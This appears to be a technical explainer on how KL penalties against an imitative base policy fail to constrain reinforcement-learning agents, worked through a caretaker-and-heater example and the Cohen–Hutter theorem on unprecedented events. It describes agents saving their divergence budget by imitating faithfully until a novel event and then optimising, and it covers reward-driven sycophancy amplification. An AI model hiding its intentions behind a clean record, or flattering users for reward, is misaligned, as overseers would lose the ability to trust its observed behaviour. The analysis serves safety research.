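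An imitator that kept Laplace's assumption would still give a probability of 1 in 10,002 that the caretaker leaves the heater on during the power cut. That would be too low for most people, who do behave differently when the lights go out. A more reasonable imitator would learn from how she reacted to earlier surprises. If the log of 10,000 nights includes only twelve, such as the first snow and the first burst pipe, and she turned the heater off each time, Laplace's rule applied to those twelve observations gives a probability of $1/14$, or about 7%, that she leaves it on at the next surprise.

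### The dominance bound

The same reasoning covers whole sequences of acts. Hutter calls the following property dominance. For any hypothesis $\nu$ in the mixture and any sequence $x_{1:n}$,

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) \;\ge\; w(\nu)\,\nu(x_{1:n}).$$

The inequality follows because the mixture's probability is a sum of non-negative terms $w(\nu)\,\nu(x_{1:n})$ and is therefore at least as large as any one of them. It also holds from any later time onwards, with the posterior weight in place of the prior weight.

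When the power cut happens, "careful until a power cut" has a weight of 1/1,001, and it gives probability 1 to the heater being on every night for the following year. The mixture must therefore give the whole year of neglect a probability of at least 1/1,001, the same lower bound as for the first night alone.

Dominance is also what makes a mixture a good imitator. If $\mu$ is the caretaker's true policy and the mixture includes it, the ratio $\mu(x_{1:n})/\xi(x_{1:n})$ can never exceed $1/w(\mu)$. Taking logarithms and averaging over what she does gives

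$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\xi) \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

If the prior gives the true hypothesis a weight of one in a million, the total divergence from caretaker to imitator is at most 13.8 nats, however long she works. But a bound of this kind holds for every hypothesis with positive weight, so the imitator also stays close to the behaviour of a caretaker who would burn the building down. A designer could prevent this by giving that hypothesis a weight of zero, but no evidence could then raise that weight, even if the hypothesis were true.

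The guarantee also allows for mistakes. For a fully predictable caretaker, Hutter shows that the probabilities the mixture gives to acts she does not perform add up to at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$ over all time. If $w(\mu)$ is 1 in 1,000, this bound is 6.9, which would allow the mixture to give such acts a probability of 0.1% on nearly 7,000 occasions. The sum covers only histories that she produces, so the guarantee does not apply to the other histories an optimiser creates by acting differently.

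### Chance in the caretaker, ignorance about her

A probability of 0.1% can mean that the caretaker leaves the heater on at random about one night in a thousand. It can also mean that she does so either always or never, and that the chance of "always" is one in a thousand. These two imitators make identical predictions for tonight and very different ones after that:

| | Random lapses, rate known | Always or never, unknown which |
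|---|---|---|
| Probability that the heater is on tonight | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Probability for tomorrow, if it is on tonight | 0.1% | 100% |
| Probability of ten nights in a row | 1 in $10^{30}$ | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same in nats | 69.1 | 6.9 |

If the imitator's uncertainty comes entirely from chance in the subject's behaviour, lapses on ten nights are independent and their probabilities multiply. But if it comes entirely from missing information about the subject, the first night shows whether the subject lapses, and the other nine go the same way. This difference determines how much divergence from the imitator an optimiser incurs by making a rare act permanent.

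An imitator's uncertainty about ordinary nights shrinks quickly, because a single night without the act rules out the hypothesis that the subject performs it every night. The hypothesis that the subject performs it after every power cut can be ruled out only if the data include a power cut.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) combine chance and ignorance in an example about an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. For each client, she decides which of four features the restaurant should have, such as a Michelin star or plenty of vegetarian dishes. A hypothesis about her sets twelve probabilities, one for each combination of client and feature. Each probability is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 531,441 hypotheses. The probabilities within a hypothesis represent chance, since a client may want vegetarian dishes two nights in three, while the weights across hypotheses represent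 ignorance. The paper assumes that the agent's true policy is among the hypotheses, which holds by construction in the example but can't be checked for real people.

### What cross-entropy rewards

Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives zero probability to a token that then appears, the loss is infinite. Giving a small probability to a token that never appears increases the loss very little.

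Suppose a log of 10,000 nights contains one lapse. A model that gives a lapse a probability of 1 in 10,000 each night has a total loss of about 10.2 nats, with 9.2 from the lapse and 1 from all the clean nights. A model that gives it a probability of one in a billion has a total loss of 20.7 nats. If there had been no lapse, the first model's loss would have been only 1 nat higher than the second's.

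If the log contains no lapses, however, a model minimizes its loss by giving them a probability of exactly zero. Cross-entropy training on one caretaker's clean record therefore does nothing to keep that probability above zero, but variety in the training data can.

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) describes the ideal case, in which each training sequence comes from a different source. For example, a model might read the logs of many caretakers and have to predict each log from its first night. Some caretakers with ten clean nights slip on the eleventh, and a model that gave this zero probability would have an infinite loss on their logs. With unlimited data, a large enough model and perfect optimisation, the predictor with the lowest loss is exactly the Bayesian mixture over the population of sources. Text from the web also comes from many authors,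 so a language model likewise has to judge from a passage what its author might write next.

### How far neural networks behave like mixtures

Aswadi and colleagues tested the idea on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained one on sequences of coin flips, each sequence from a coin whose bias was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, which is Laplace's problem. They let the network continue a sequence many times and recorded the proportion of ones in each completed sequence. These proportions would be nearly the same every time if the network's uncertainty came only from the randomness of the flips, but uncertainty about the coin's bias spreads them out. After 32 flips with 5 ones, the spread closely matched the exact Bayesian posterior, and with no flips to start from, it matched the uniform prior.

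The method matters because different posteriors can give identical predictions, as Aswadi and colleagues point out. If a network gives the next act a probability of 0.1%, that figure alone does not show whether it reflects randomness in the subject's behaviour or the network's uncertainty about it.

They also reproduced two departures from the Bayesian ideal that others had reported. When the training sequences come from a fixed list of tasks, the best predictor considers only the tasks on the list. Raventós and colleagues found that, as the list grew, transformers began to behave as if other tasks were possible too. Carroll and colleagues found that, with lists of intermediate length, transformers behaved this way at first but specialised in the listed tasks as training continued. Networks can therefore allow for tasks that an ideal mixture would rule out, and the amount of training affects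 whether they continue to do so.

Falck and colleagues concluded in 2024 that large language models are not Bayesian in general. Kim, Lee and colleagues explain the test behind this conclusion in *From Drift to Coherence* (2026). If a Bayesian predictor gives an answer a 40% probability, it should still give that answer 40% on average after taking in further answers drawn from its own predictions. Falck and colleagues found that language models violated this property, called the martingale property, on artificial tasks such as generating random numbers.

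Kim and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, on ordinary multiple-choice questions by having it answer the same question repeatedly in one sequence. Its average probabilities drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled. Adding five answers to the prompt, each sampled from the model in the usual way, largely removed the drift. They acknowledge that the martingale property requires stable averages, but that stable averages don't prove the property holds.

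These tests did not examine acts missing from the training data. The argument about imitators requires only that a network give small but not negligible probabilities to acts its subject would never perform. A network that fails the martingale test may still do this, because the argument does not depend on exact Bayesian updating. The dispute does cast doubt on how large those probabilities are. The figure of 1 in 1,001 was calculated for a mixture, and no theorem guarantees a similar figure for a trained network.

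### When the imitator is too certain

Some trained imitators have the opposite fault. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studied simulated robots, whose actions are continuous. The base policy was a neural network trained on an expert's demonstrations. In each state it predicted a normal distribution over actions, with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$.

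The variance collapsed towards zero far from the demonstrations, where it should have been largest because the network had the least evidence about what the expert would do. Training used the same logarithmic loss as a language model's, but only in states the expert had visited, so the loss did not penalise overconfidence anywhere else.

The effect on the penalty follows from the KL divergence between two normal distributions. If the new policy has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

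$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

Suppose both policies have the same variance and their means differ by 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 nats at a variance of 0.01, 5 nats at 0.001 and 50 nats at 0.0001. Rudner and colleagues show that the penalty's gradient also grows in proportion to $1/\sigma_0^2$. The penalty therefore pulls the new policy hardest towards the base policy's mean where that mean is only a guess.

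To isolate the effect of the base policy's variance, they fixed its mean at one that achieved 60% of the best possible performance and tested constant variances of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001 on simulated locomotion tasks. As the variance fell, the penalty and the gradients grew sharply, training became unstable, and the policy's returns stagnated or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

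Several obvious repairs failed. Rewarding the network for spreading its predictions helped a little, but the variance was still higher near the demonstrations than away from them. Averaging an ensemble of networks kept the variance from collapsing in some regions but not others. Setting a minimum variance kept the penalty finite, but the penalty still discouraged the policy from departing from the network's bad guesses.

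To fix this, Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, whose variance grows with distance from the data. The clearest test was a task in which a simulated five-fingered hand learns to open a door from 25 demonstrations. All the base policies had the same mean, which alone succeeded about 80% of the time. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles, the trained policies succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse. With the Gaussian process's variance, success reached nearly 100%. On a running task with 15,000 data points, the Gaussian process increased the time for each round of training from 12 seconds to 46.5, though Rudner and colleagues call the extra computing time modest.

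In the door task, the reward was whether the door opened, and the simulated hand could try anything without doing harm. Wide uncertainty away from the demonstrations helped because it let the optimiser find better actions than the base policy's guesses. With a proxy reward, the same freedom would let it find actions that the designers would reject. A collapsed variance does not prevent bad behaviour, though, because the network then concentrates probability around its mean prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. When Rudner and colleagues gave such a network a new door position, it predicted the wrong path for the hand with high confidence.

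## How an optimiser turns a small probability into a lasting policy

Suppose an optimiser controls the heater when the building has its first power cut, and its reward favours leaving the heater on every night afterwards. The base policy is an imitator that still gives some weight to the hypothesis "careful until a power cut". How far does a policy of leaving the heater on for the next hundred nights diverge from the imitator?

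### A hundred nights after the power cut

Let the weights be 0.999 for "careful" and 0.001 for "careful until a power cut". This time "careful" allows for accidents, so it gives a one-in-a-billion probability that the heater is left on each night, independently of other nights. Under "careful until a power cut", the probability is 1 every night after the cut. The caretaker really is careful, so "careful" is the trusted policy.

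On the first night, the mixture gives leaving the heater on a probability of just over 0.001, so a policy that is certain to do it diverges from the mixture by about $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats. Bayes' rule then updates the weights. "Careful until a power cut" gave this action a probability of 1, and "careful" gave it a probability of one in a billion. The odds therefore shift by a factor of a billion, from about a thousand to one against "careful until a power cut" to about a million to one in its favour. On the second night, the mixture gives leaving the heater on a probability close to 1, and a policy that is certain to do it diverges by only about a millionth of a nat.

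The table compares this with two other base policies. One gives the act an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 each night, and the other is the careful caretaker's own policy.

| Divergence in nats | Mixture | Independent 1 in 1,000 | Careful caretaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| First night | 6.9 | 6.9 | 20.7 |
| Second night | 0.000001 | 6.9 | 20.7 |
| All 100 nights | 6.9 | 691 | 2,072 |

The total for the mixture also follows from the probability of the whole run, which is $0.999\times(10^{-9})^{100}+0.001\times 1$, or almost exactly 0.001, so the dominance bound is almost tight.

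The divergence stays small even if the imitator has no hypothesis under which the caretaker *always* leaves the heater on. Suppose it instead gives the same weight of 0.001 to the hypothesis that after a power cut she leaves it on at some unknown rate, with every rate between 0 and 1 equally plausible. By Laplace's calculation, the probability that she leaves it on for a hundred nights in a row is then $0.001/101$, and the divergence is 11.5 nats, about a sixtieth of the 691 nats for independent chances. The divergence now keeps growing after the first night, but by the hundredth night it grows by only a hundredth of a nat per night.

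### When a model counts its own acts as evidence

The divergence falls so quickly because the imitator updates its posterior weights on the agent's actions as if the caretaker had performed them. The agent left the heater on, and the imitator counted this as evidence about how the caretaker behaves.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this mistake self-delusion. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. If the model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks each box half the time. In all its data, the opened box held the prize, so after picking box 1 the model is certain that the prize is there. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that instead.

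The correct procedure is to treat the model's own act as an intervention, which Ortega and colleagues write as $\mathrm{do}(a)$. With $\theta$ for the hidden fact, $a$ for the act and $o$ for what the model then observes, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a), \qquad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

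The intervention drops the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that the expert would have taken this action if $\theta$ were true. The model can still learn from the action's consequences, but not from the fact that it took the action.

A second example shows how self-delusion can survive contrary evidence. A gambling machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitating the expert happens to pull arm 3. If it counts this as the expert's choice, the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, rise by a factor of 6. If the arm then fails to pay out, the odds fall by a factor of 3, which still leaves them twice as high as before the pull.

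Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each way of updating. When the model counted its own actions as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of those, it pulled arm 3 nineteen times out of twenty and got five payouts in all. When it treated its actions as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of every run. Three runs only illustrate the pattern, but the arithmetic of the failed pull explains it.

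These models had no reward to maximise, so they fell into one delusion or another by chance. An optimiser can select a delusion that increases its reward. If the imitator treated the agent's actions as interventions, its weights would stay at 0.999 and 0.001, and the agent's behaviour over the hundred nights would diverge from the imitator's by 691 nats.

Self-delusion matters less when the model's observations reveal the hidden fact clearly enough. Suppose, however, that the caretaker leaves an angry note the next morning, and that such a note is a thousand times more likely if she is careful. One night with the heater on has made the odds a million to one that she isn't careful, so an imitator that takes the note into account still has odds of a thousand to one. A second night with the heater on multiplies those odds by a billion.

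Ortega and colleagues argue that language models can make the same mistake, because the text a model conditions on includes its own earlier words. They imagine a fast-food chatbot that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after the customer has told it twice that the menu is tacos. They expect the problem to be serious when the conversation contains little information about what the model doesn't know.

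Several experiments have measured a similar effect. For example, *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that the more often a sentence has been repeated in a text, the more likely a language model is to repeat it again. The effect was stronger for sentences with a higher initial probability, so it may be weaker for the acts discussed here, which start out unlikely.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small instruction-tuned models in a situation much like the failed pull. Each model was given a record of a failed call to a software tool and its error message, and had to continue from there. The record raised the log-probability of writing the same call again by 17.4 nats, about 1 nat per token. Among four candidate actions, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

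To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that did not indicate success or failure. The mere presence of the call in the text accounted for 83% of the effect, which looks more like copying than a mistaken inference about an author. Whatever the reason, if such a model served as the base policy, repeating the call would diverge from it far less than making the call the first time.

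It is less clear how far this extends to larger models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum and inserted errors into the record of their earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn, even those with over 200 billion parameters. But Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less inclined to continue a text, or that removing earlier reasoning from the record may have helped. If the first explanation is right, the base policy would often lack this protection, because it is often a model from before reinforcement learning.

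### How large a reward offsets the penalty

The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty applies to whole runs as well as to single responses. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Write $\tau$ for a run of acts and $r(\tau)$ for its total reward. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi_\star$ and rearranging gives $r(\tau)=\beta\ln Z+\beta\ln\big(\pi_\star(\tau)/\pi_{\text{base}}(\tau)\big)$. Substituting this for the reward in the penalised objective gives

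$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(\tau)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\star).$$

The term $\beta\ln Z$ is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi_\star$. This assumes that the policy controls everything in the run. If chance events occur between acts, the agent can't reweight them, but a similar formula holds for each act, with a suitable measure of future reward in the exponent.

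Suppose leaving the heater on for all hundred nights earns a total of $G$ more than turning it off every night. Practically all the imitator's probability lies on these two runs, so the best policy gives them the odds

$$\frac{\pi_\star(\text{always on})}{\pi_\star(\text{always off})}=\frac{0.001}{0.999}\,e^{G/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and a total gain of 0.69, the exponential is $e^{6.9}$, or about 1,000. Multiplying the imitator's odds of 1 to 999 by this factor makes them roughly even, so the best policy leaves the heater on for all hundred nights with a probability of about 50%. That probability is 13% for a gain of 0.5 and 96% for a gain of 1.

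A gain of 0.69 over a hundred nights is about 0.007 per night. If each night with the heater on earned an extra 0.01, the gain would offset the penalty after 69 nights, and every later night would add a net gain. A longer run therefore favours the switch. The gain needed over a hundred nights would rise to 69 if the base policy had an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 each night, and to 207 if the base policy were the caretaker herself.

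*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) offers another interpretation of the formula, in which the base policy acts as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ acts as the evidence. A gain of 0.69 at $\beta=0.1$ then counts as 6.9 nats of evidence for leaving the heater on. The imitator left the odd hypothesis at a probability of 0.001 because it had seen no power cuts. The reward now makes up for that missing evidence, although it contains no information about the caretaker.

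### Which behaviours become more common

A developer usually wants to know how much more common a certain kind of behaviour will become, whatever the exact run. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for this. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Let $g$ be 1 when a response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. With $\beta$ as the penalty coefficient (their own $\beta$ is its inverse), the change in its probability is

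$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\star}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big).$$

Under $\pi_\star$, the expected value of $g$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$, where $Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$. Subtracting $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]$ leaves the covariance of $g$ and $e^{r/\beta}$ under the base policy, divided by $Z$. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the base policy's responses.

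If $p$ is the base probability of the behaviour, the covariance equals $p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)$, where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses that show the behaviour and $m_0$ is the average over the rest. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a confident base policy nearly eliminates the amplification because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, but this holds only when optimisation is weak. In the heater example, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.001, yet a gain of 0.69 raises the probability from 0.1% to about 50% because $m_1$ is nearly a thousand times $m_0$.

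A behaviour's average reward can also be a misleading guide to whether optimisation will make it more common. Suppose responses that correct the user all score 0.1, while responses that agree score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 1. On average, the agreeing responses score a tenth as much. Optimisation makes them slightly rarer under a strong penalty of $\beta=10$, but much more common at $\beta=0.1$, where $m_1$ is about 221 and $m_0$ about 2.7. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few rare, very high-scoring responses can reverse the direction of the change. A developer who tested only the weakly optimised model would wrongly expect stronger optimisation to make agreement rarer.

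They also checked the link between reward and behaviour on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Selecting for reward made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. This supports the formula, but because sycophancy is common, the experiment does not test the formula at probabilities as low as one in a thousand. Sycophancy also probably has more to do with people's preferences than with an imitator's ignorance.

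### The best of many samples

Selection can have the same effect without any training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a developer draws $n$ responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. A response of probability $p$ appears at least once among $n$ samples with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which is about 63% at $n=1/p$ and about 95% at $n=3/p$.

Suppose the developer samples whole hundred-night runs from the imitator, adding each night's act to the history before sampling the next. If the heater is on the first night, the imitator predicts that it will be on every night after, so about one run in a thousand has it on for all hundred nights. A thousand samples will probably include such a run. If the chances were independent from night to night, the developer would need about $10^{300}$ samples.

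The size of the gain also doesn't matter in best-of-$n$. If the always-on run scores only 0.001 more than the others, it is still selected whenever it appears. Under the penalty with $\beta=0.1$, the same gain would raise the run's probability by only about 1% of its original value. Shapira and colleagues also derive a covariance formula for best-of-$n$, in which a power of the response's rank replaces the exponential of its reward.

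Researchers commonly took the divergence of best-of-$n$ from the base policy to be $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound. In their example, the base policy has two equally likely outputs, and the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is fairly accurate when every response is so unlikely that the $n$ samples rarely include the same one twice.

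In the heater example, the formula gives a divergence of 5.9 nats for a thousand samples, but the true figure is about 3.7. For a million samples, the formula gives 12.8 nats, but the true figure is 6.9. At that point the always-on run is practically certain to win, so drawing more samples can't raise the divergence above 6.9.

### How an agent can save its budget

A divergence of 6.9 nats averages 0.069 nats per night over a hundred nights and 0.0069 over a thousand. A developer watching the average would see the agent appear to move closer to the base policy the longer it left the heater on.

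The same average divergence per night can allow very different behaviour. If the base policy has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 each night of leaving the heater on, a policy that diverges from it by an average of 0.069 nats per night can leave the heater on about three nights in a hundred. If the base policy is the mixture, a policy with the same average divergence can leave it on all hundred nights. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

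A limit on the total is more informative, but it has to be tight. With a limit of 6.9 nats, the agent can leave the heater on for all hundred nights with certainty. With a tighter limit, it can still do so with a probability of about 50% at 2.8 nats, 22% at 1 nat and 4% at 0.1 nats.

The agent doesn't have to use its budget straight away. Because the total is an expected sum over steps, it splits at any step $t$ according to the chain rule for KL divergence,

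$$\mathrm{KL}_{1:m}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\mathrm{KL}_{1:t}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})+\mathbb{E}_{x_{1:t}\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}_{t+1:m}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\mid x_{1:t})\big],$$

where the last term is the divergence after step $t$, given what has happened so far.

If the agent copies the imitator exactly up to step $t$, the first term on the right is zero and the whole budget is left for later. Cohen and colleagues point out that, when the reward doesn't require urgent action, an agent can imitate the base policy until something unprecedented happens and only then start optimising. In their language-model experiment, the agents had the opportunity to optimise from the start and used most of their budget in the first few replies.

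Waiting matters in the heater example too. On an ordinary night the imitator has 10,000 clean nights to learn from, but it has no examples of nights after a power cut. An agent with a budget of 7 nats could behave exactly like the imitator for years before the first cut. An observer comparing the two would gain no evidence that they differed, and the agent's good record would not show what it would do after the cut.

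### Why two policies near the base policy can be far apart

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that if London is 50 miles from Oxford and 50 miles from Cambridge, Oxford and Cambridge can't be more than 100 miles apart. The earlier example of an exact copy of the imitator already broke this rule, because the caretaker never did something the copy sometimes did. To prove the general result, Cohen and colleagues let the imitator's probability $p$ of that act shrink toward zero. The caretaker's divergence from the imitator, $\ln(1/(1-p))$, then also approaches zero, while the copy's divergence from the caretaker stays infinite.

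The failure doesn't require a probability of exactly zero. In the heater example, the caretaker can leave the heater on by accident, so every divergence is finite. Over the hundred nights, she diverges from the imitator by about 0.001 nats and the agent diverges from the imitator by 6.9, but the agent diverges from her by 2,072. The order of the policies doesn't explain the gap either. The imitator diverges from her by about 2.1 nats, so if the triangle inequality held, the agent would diverge from her by at most about 9.

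An exact identity shows where the other 2,065 nats come from:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{trusted})=\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{base})+\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{trusted}}(\tau)}\right].$$

The last term measures how much more likely the agent's runs are under the imitator than under the caretaker. The always-on run has probability 1 in 1,000 under the imitator and 1 in $10^{900}$ under the caretaker, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2,065. The imitator rarely produces this run, so its own divergence from the caretaker remains small. The agent produces it every time, so for the agent the last term is the full 2,065.

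## The theorem on new situations

The caretaker example assumed a weight of about 1 in 1,000 for the hypothesis "careful until a power cut". Cohen and colleagues instead derive such weights from the lengths of computer programs. Their main theorem uses those lengths to set an upper limit on how far a policy must diverge from the imitator, after something new has happened, to achieve nearly the highest possible value. This limit does not depend on how safe the demonstrators are.

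### Hypotheses as computer programs

The theorem is about an idealised imitator based on a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The imitator's hypotheses are all the computer programs that predict the next symbol in a sequence. Each program receives the history so far and an unlimited supply of random coin flips, and outputs a symbol. The coin flips let a program represent chance. For example, a program that leaves the heater on only when ten flips all land heads will do so about one night in a thousand. Some programs run forever on certain histories without outputting a symbol, so the probabilities they give to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, but this doesn't affect the argument.

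Every program is a string of bits in some fixed programming language. A program of $\ell$ bits has a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, which is the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for each bit. A 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, and every further bit halves the weight. The weights add up to 1 if no program is the beginning of a longer one and every endless string of bits begins with some program.

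The description length $K$ of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it. A log in which the heater is off for 10,000 nights has a short description, because a short program can print "off" 10,000 times. A record of 10,000 coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than 10,000 bits. If the shortest program for "careful until a power cut" is ten bits longer than the one for "careful", the prior weight of "careful until a power cut" is 1,024 times smaller, which is close to the ratio assumed earlier.

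### The statement of the theorem

An event $E$ is a set of histories, and it happens when the agent's history becomes one of them. It is unprecedented if it has not happened before in that history. The first power cut is an unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues give another example, the set of histories after which the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House. $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that determines whether a history is in $E$.

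A utility function $U$ gives each possible lifetime of the agent a score between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected utility under the mixture $\xi$, which is both the imitator and the agent's world model.

Suppose $E$ happens for the first time after a history $h$, and let $v$ be any number below the highest value that a policy can achieve from there. According to the theorem, some policy $\pi$ has a value above $v$ and satisfies

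$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\;\le\;\Delta\ln 2 \text{ nats}, \qquad \Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d.$$

The divergence here is measured over the rest of the agent's lifetime, under the observations that make it largest. The constant $d$ is the same for every event, utility function and lifetime. The trusted policy does not appear in the formula.

### The proof

The proof builds a second program $s'$ from every program $s$ in the mixture. Until $E$ happens, $s'$ runs $s$ and copies its predictions. After that, $s'$ searches for a policy with value above $v$ and predicts that the subject will follow it.

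The new program $s'$ contains all of $s$, plus code to recognise the event, code to compute the utility, and a number that determines when the search stops. These add at most $K(E)$, $K(U)$ and $K(v\,\xi(h))$ bits respectively. The search and the instructions that join the parts add $d$ bits. Since $s'$ is at most $\Delta$ bits longer than $s$, its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of $s$.

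The two programs make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so no amount of data before then changes the ratio of their weights, as with the two hypotheses about the power cut.

When $E$ happens, the posterior weights of all the programs $s$ add up to 1, so the weights of all the programs $s'$ add up to at least $2^{-\Delta}$. From then on, every $s'$ runs the same search and predicts the same policy $\pi$. For any sequence $a$ of later acts, whatever the agent observes, the dominance bound gives

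$$\xi(a\mid h)\;\ge\;2^{-\Delta}\,\pi(a\mid h), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\xi(a\mid h)}\;\le\;\Delta\ln 2.$$

The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over what $\pi$ does, so it has the same upper limit.

Cohen and colleagues build a counterpart for every program because, with a single pair, the bound would depend on the posterior weight of the program that best describes the caretaker, which might be small. With a counterpart for every program, it doesn't matter which programs have the most weight. If the data show an extremely careful caretaker, most of the weight is on programs that predict extreme care, and their counterparts predict extreme care until $E$ and the high-value policy afterwards.

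### A hundred extra bits

If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, the divergence is at most $100\times 0.693$, or about 69 nats, whether the agent goes on to act for a hundred nights or a million. With independent nightly chances of 1 in 1,000, the divergence reached the same figure in ten nights.

In the 2024 version of the paper, the printed bound has $\Delta$ *divided* by $\log 2$, but the proof gives $\Delta$ multiplied by $\log 2$. With base-2 logarithms, $\log 2$ is 1, so the two agree and the divergence is at most 100 bits. With natural logarithms, the printed formula gives 144 nats, which is still a valid upper limit but about twice the one the proof establishes.

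Suppose the designers consider any policy with a value above $v$ too risky. A KL budget of 69 nats would still allow some of these policies, and the best policy within the budget would be one of them. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, not whether training would find them.

As in the heater example, a smaller budget makes such a policy less likely but doesn't rule it out. An agent that follows $\pi$ with 10% probability when $E$ happens, and otherwise copies the imitator, diverges from the imitator by at most 6.9 nats.

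### How large the four terms are

Whether 100 bits is realistic depends on the terms in $\Delta$. Cohen and colleagues describe $d$ as small, about as much code as it takes to write a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements, but give no figure. In an ordinary programming language, even a compact program of 1,000 characters takes up 8,000 bits, or about 5,500 nats. The larger of the two budgets in their language-model experiment was 20 nats, or about 29 bits, which is less than four characters of ordinary text.

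Programs can be much shorter in a language designed for the purpose, and $d$ could be only a few bits if planning were a built-in instruction. Changing the language changes every description length by at most the length of a program that translates between the two languages, but that fixed amount could be thousands of bits. No one has written down the language that corresponds to a trained network, so the theorem doesn't give a usable safety threshold for any real system. Its contribution is an upper bound on the divergence that doesn't increase with longer lifetimes.

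Cohen and colleagues emphasise the case in which the agent's observations include its rewards and the utility is their sum. $K(U)$ is then very small, because the program for $U$ only has to add up numbers. The mixture learns to predict the rewards from the history, so the program doesn't need to specify where they come from.

RLHF is usually different because the base policy's input text doesn't contain the reward model's scores. A program that searched for high-scoring responses would therefore have to include the reward model or some substitute for it. Copying a network with a billion parameters could take billions of bits, which would make the bound useless unless a short rule, such as "agree with the user", captured most of what the reward model scores highly.

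### The term that depends on the history

The term $K(v\,\xi(h))$ combines the target value $v$ with $\xi(h)$, the probability that the mixture gave to the history, because the program can't compute $\xi(h)$ exactly. It can estimate a policy's value multiplied by $\xi(h)$, and its estimates rise towards the true figure as it runs for longer. Since it can't divide by $\xi(h)$, it needs a target for the product, $u = v\,\xi(h)$. It stops when the estimate for some policy passes $u$. If $u$ is higher than any policy can reach, the search never ends.

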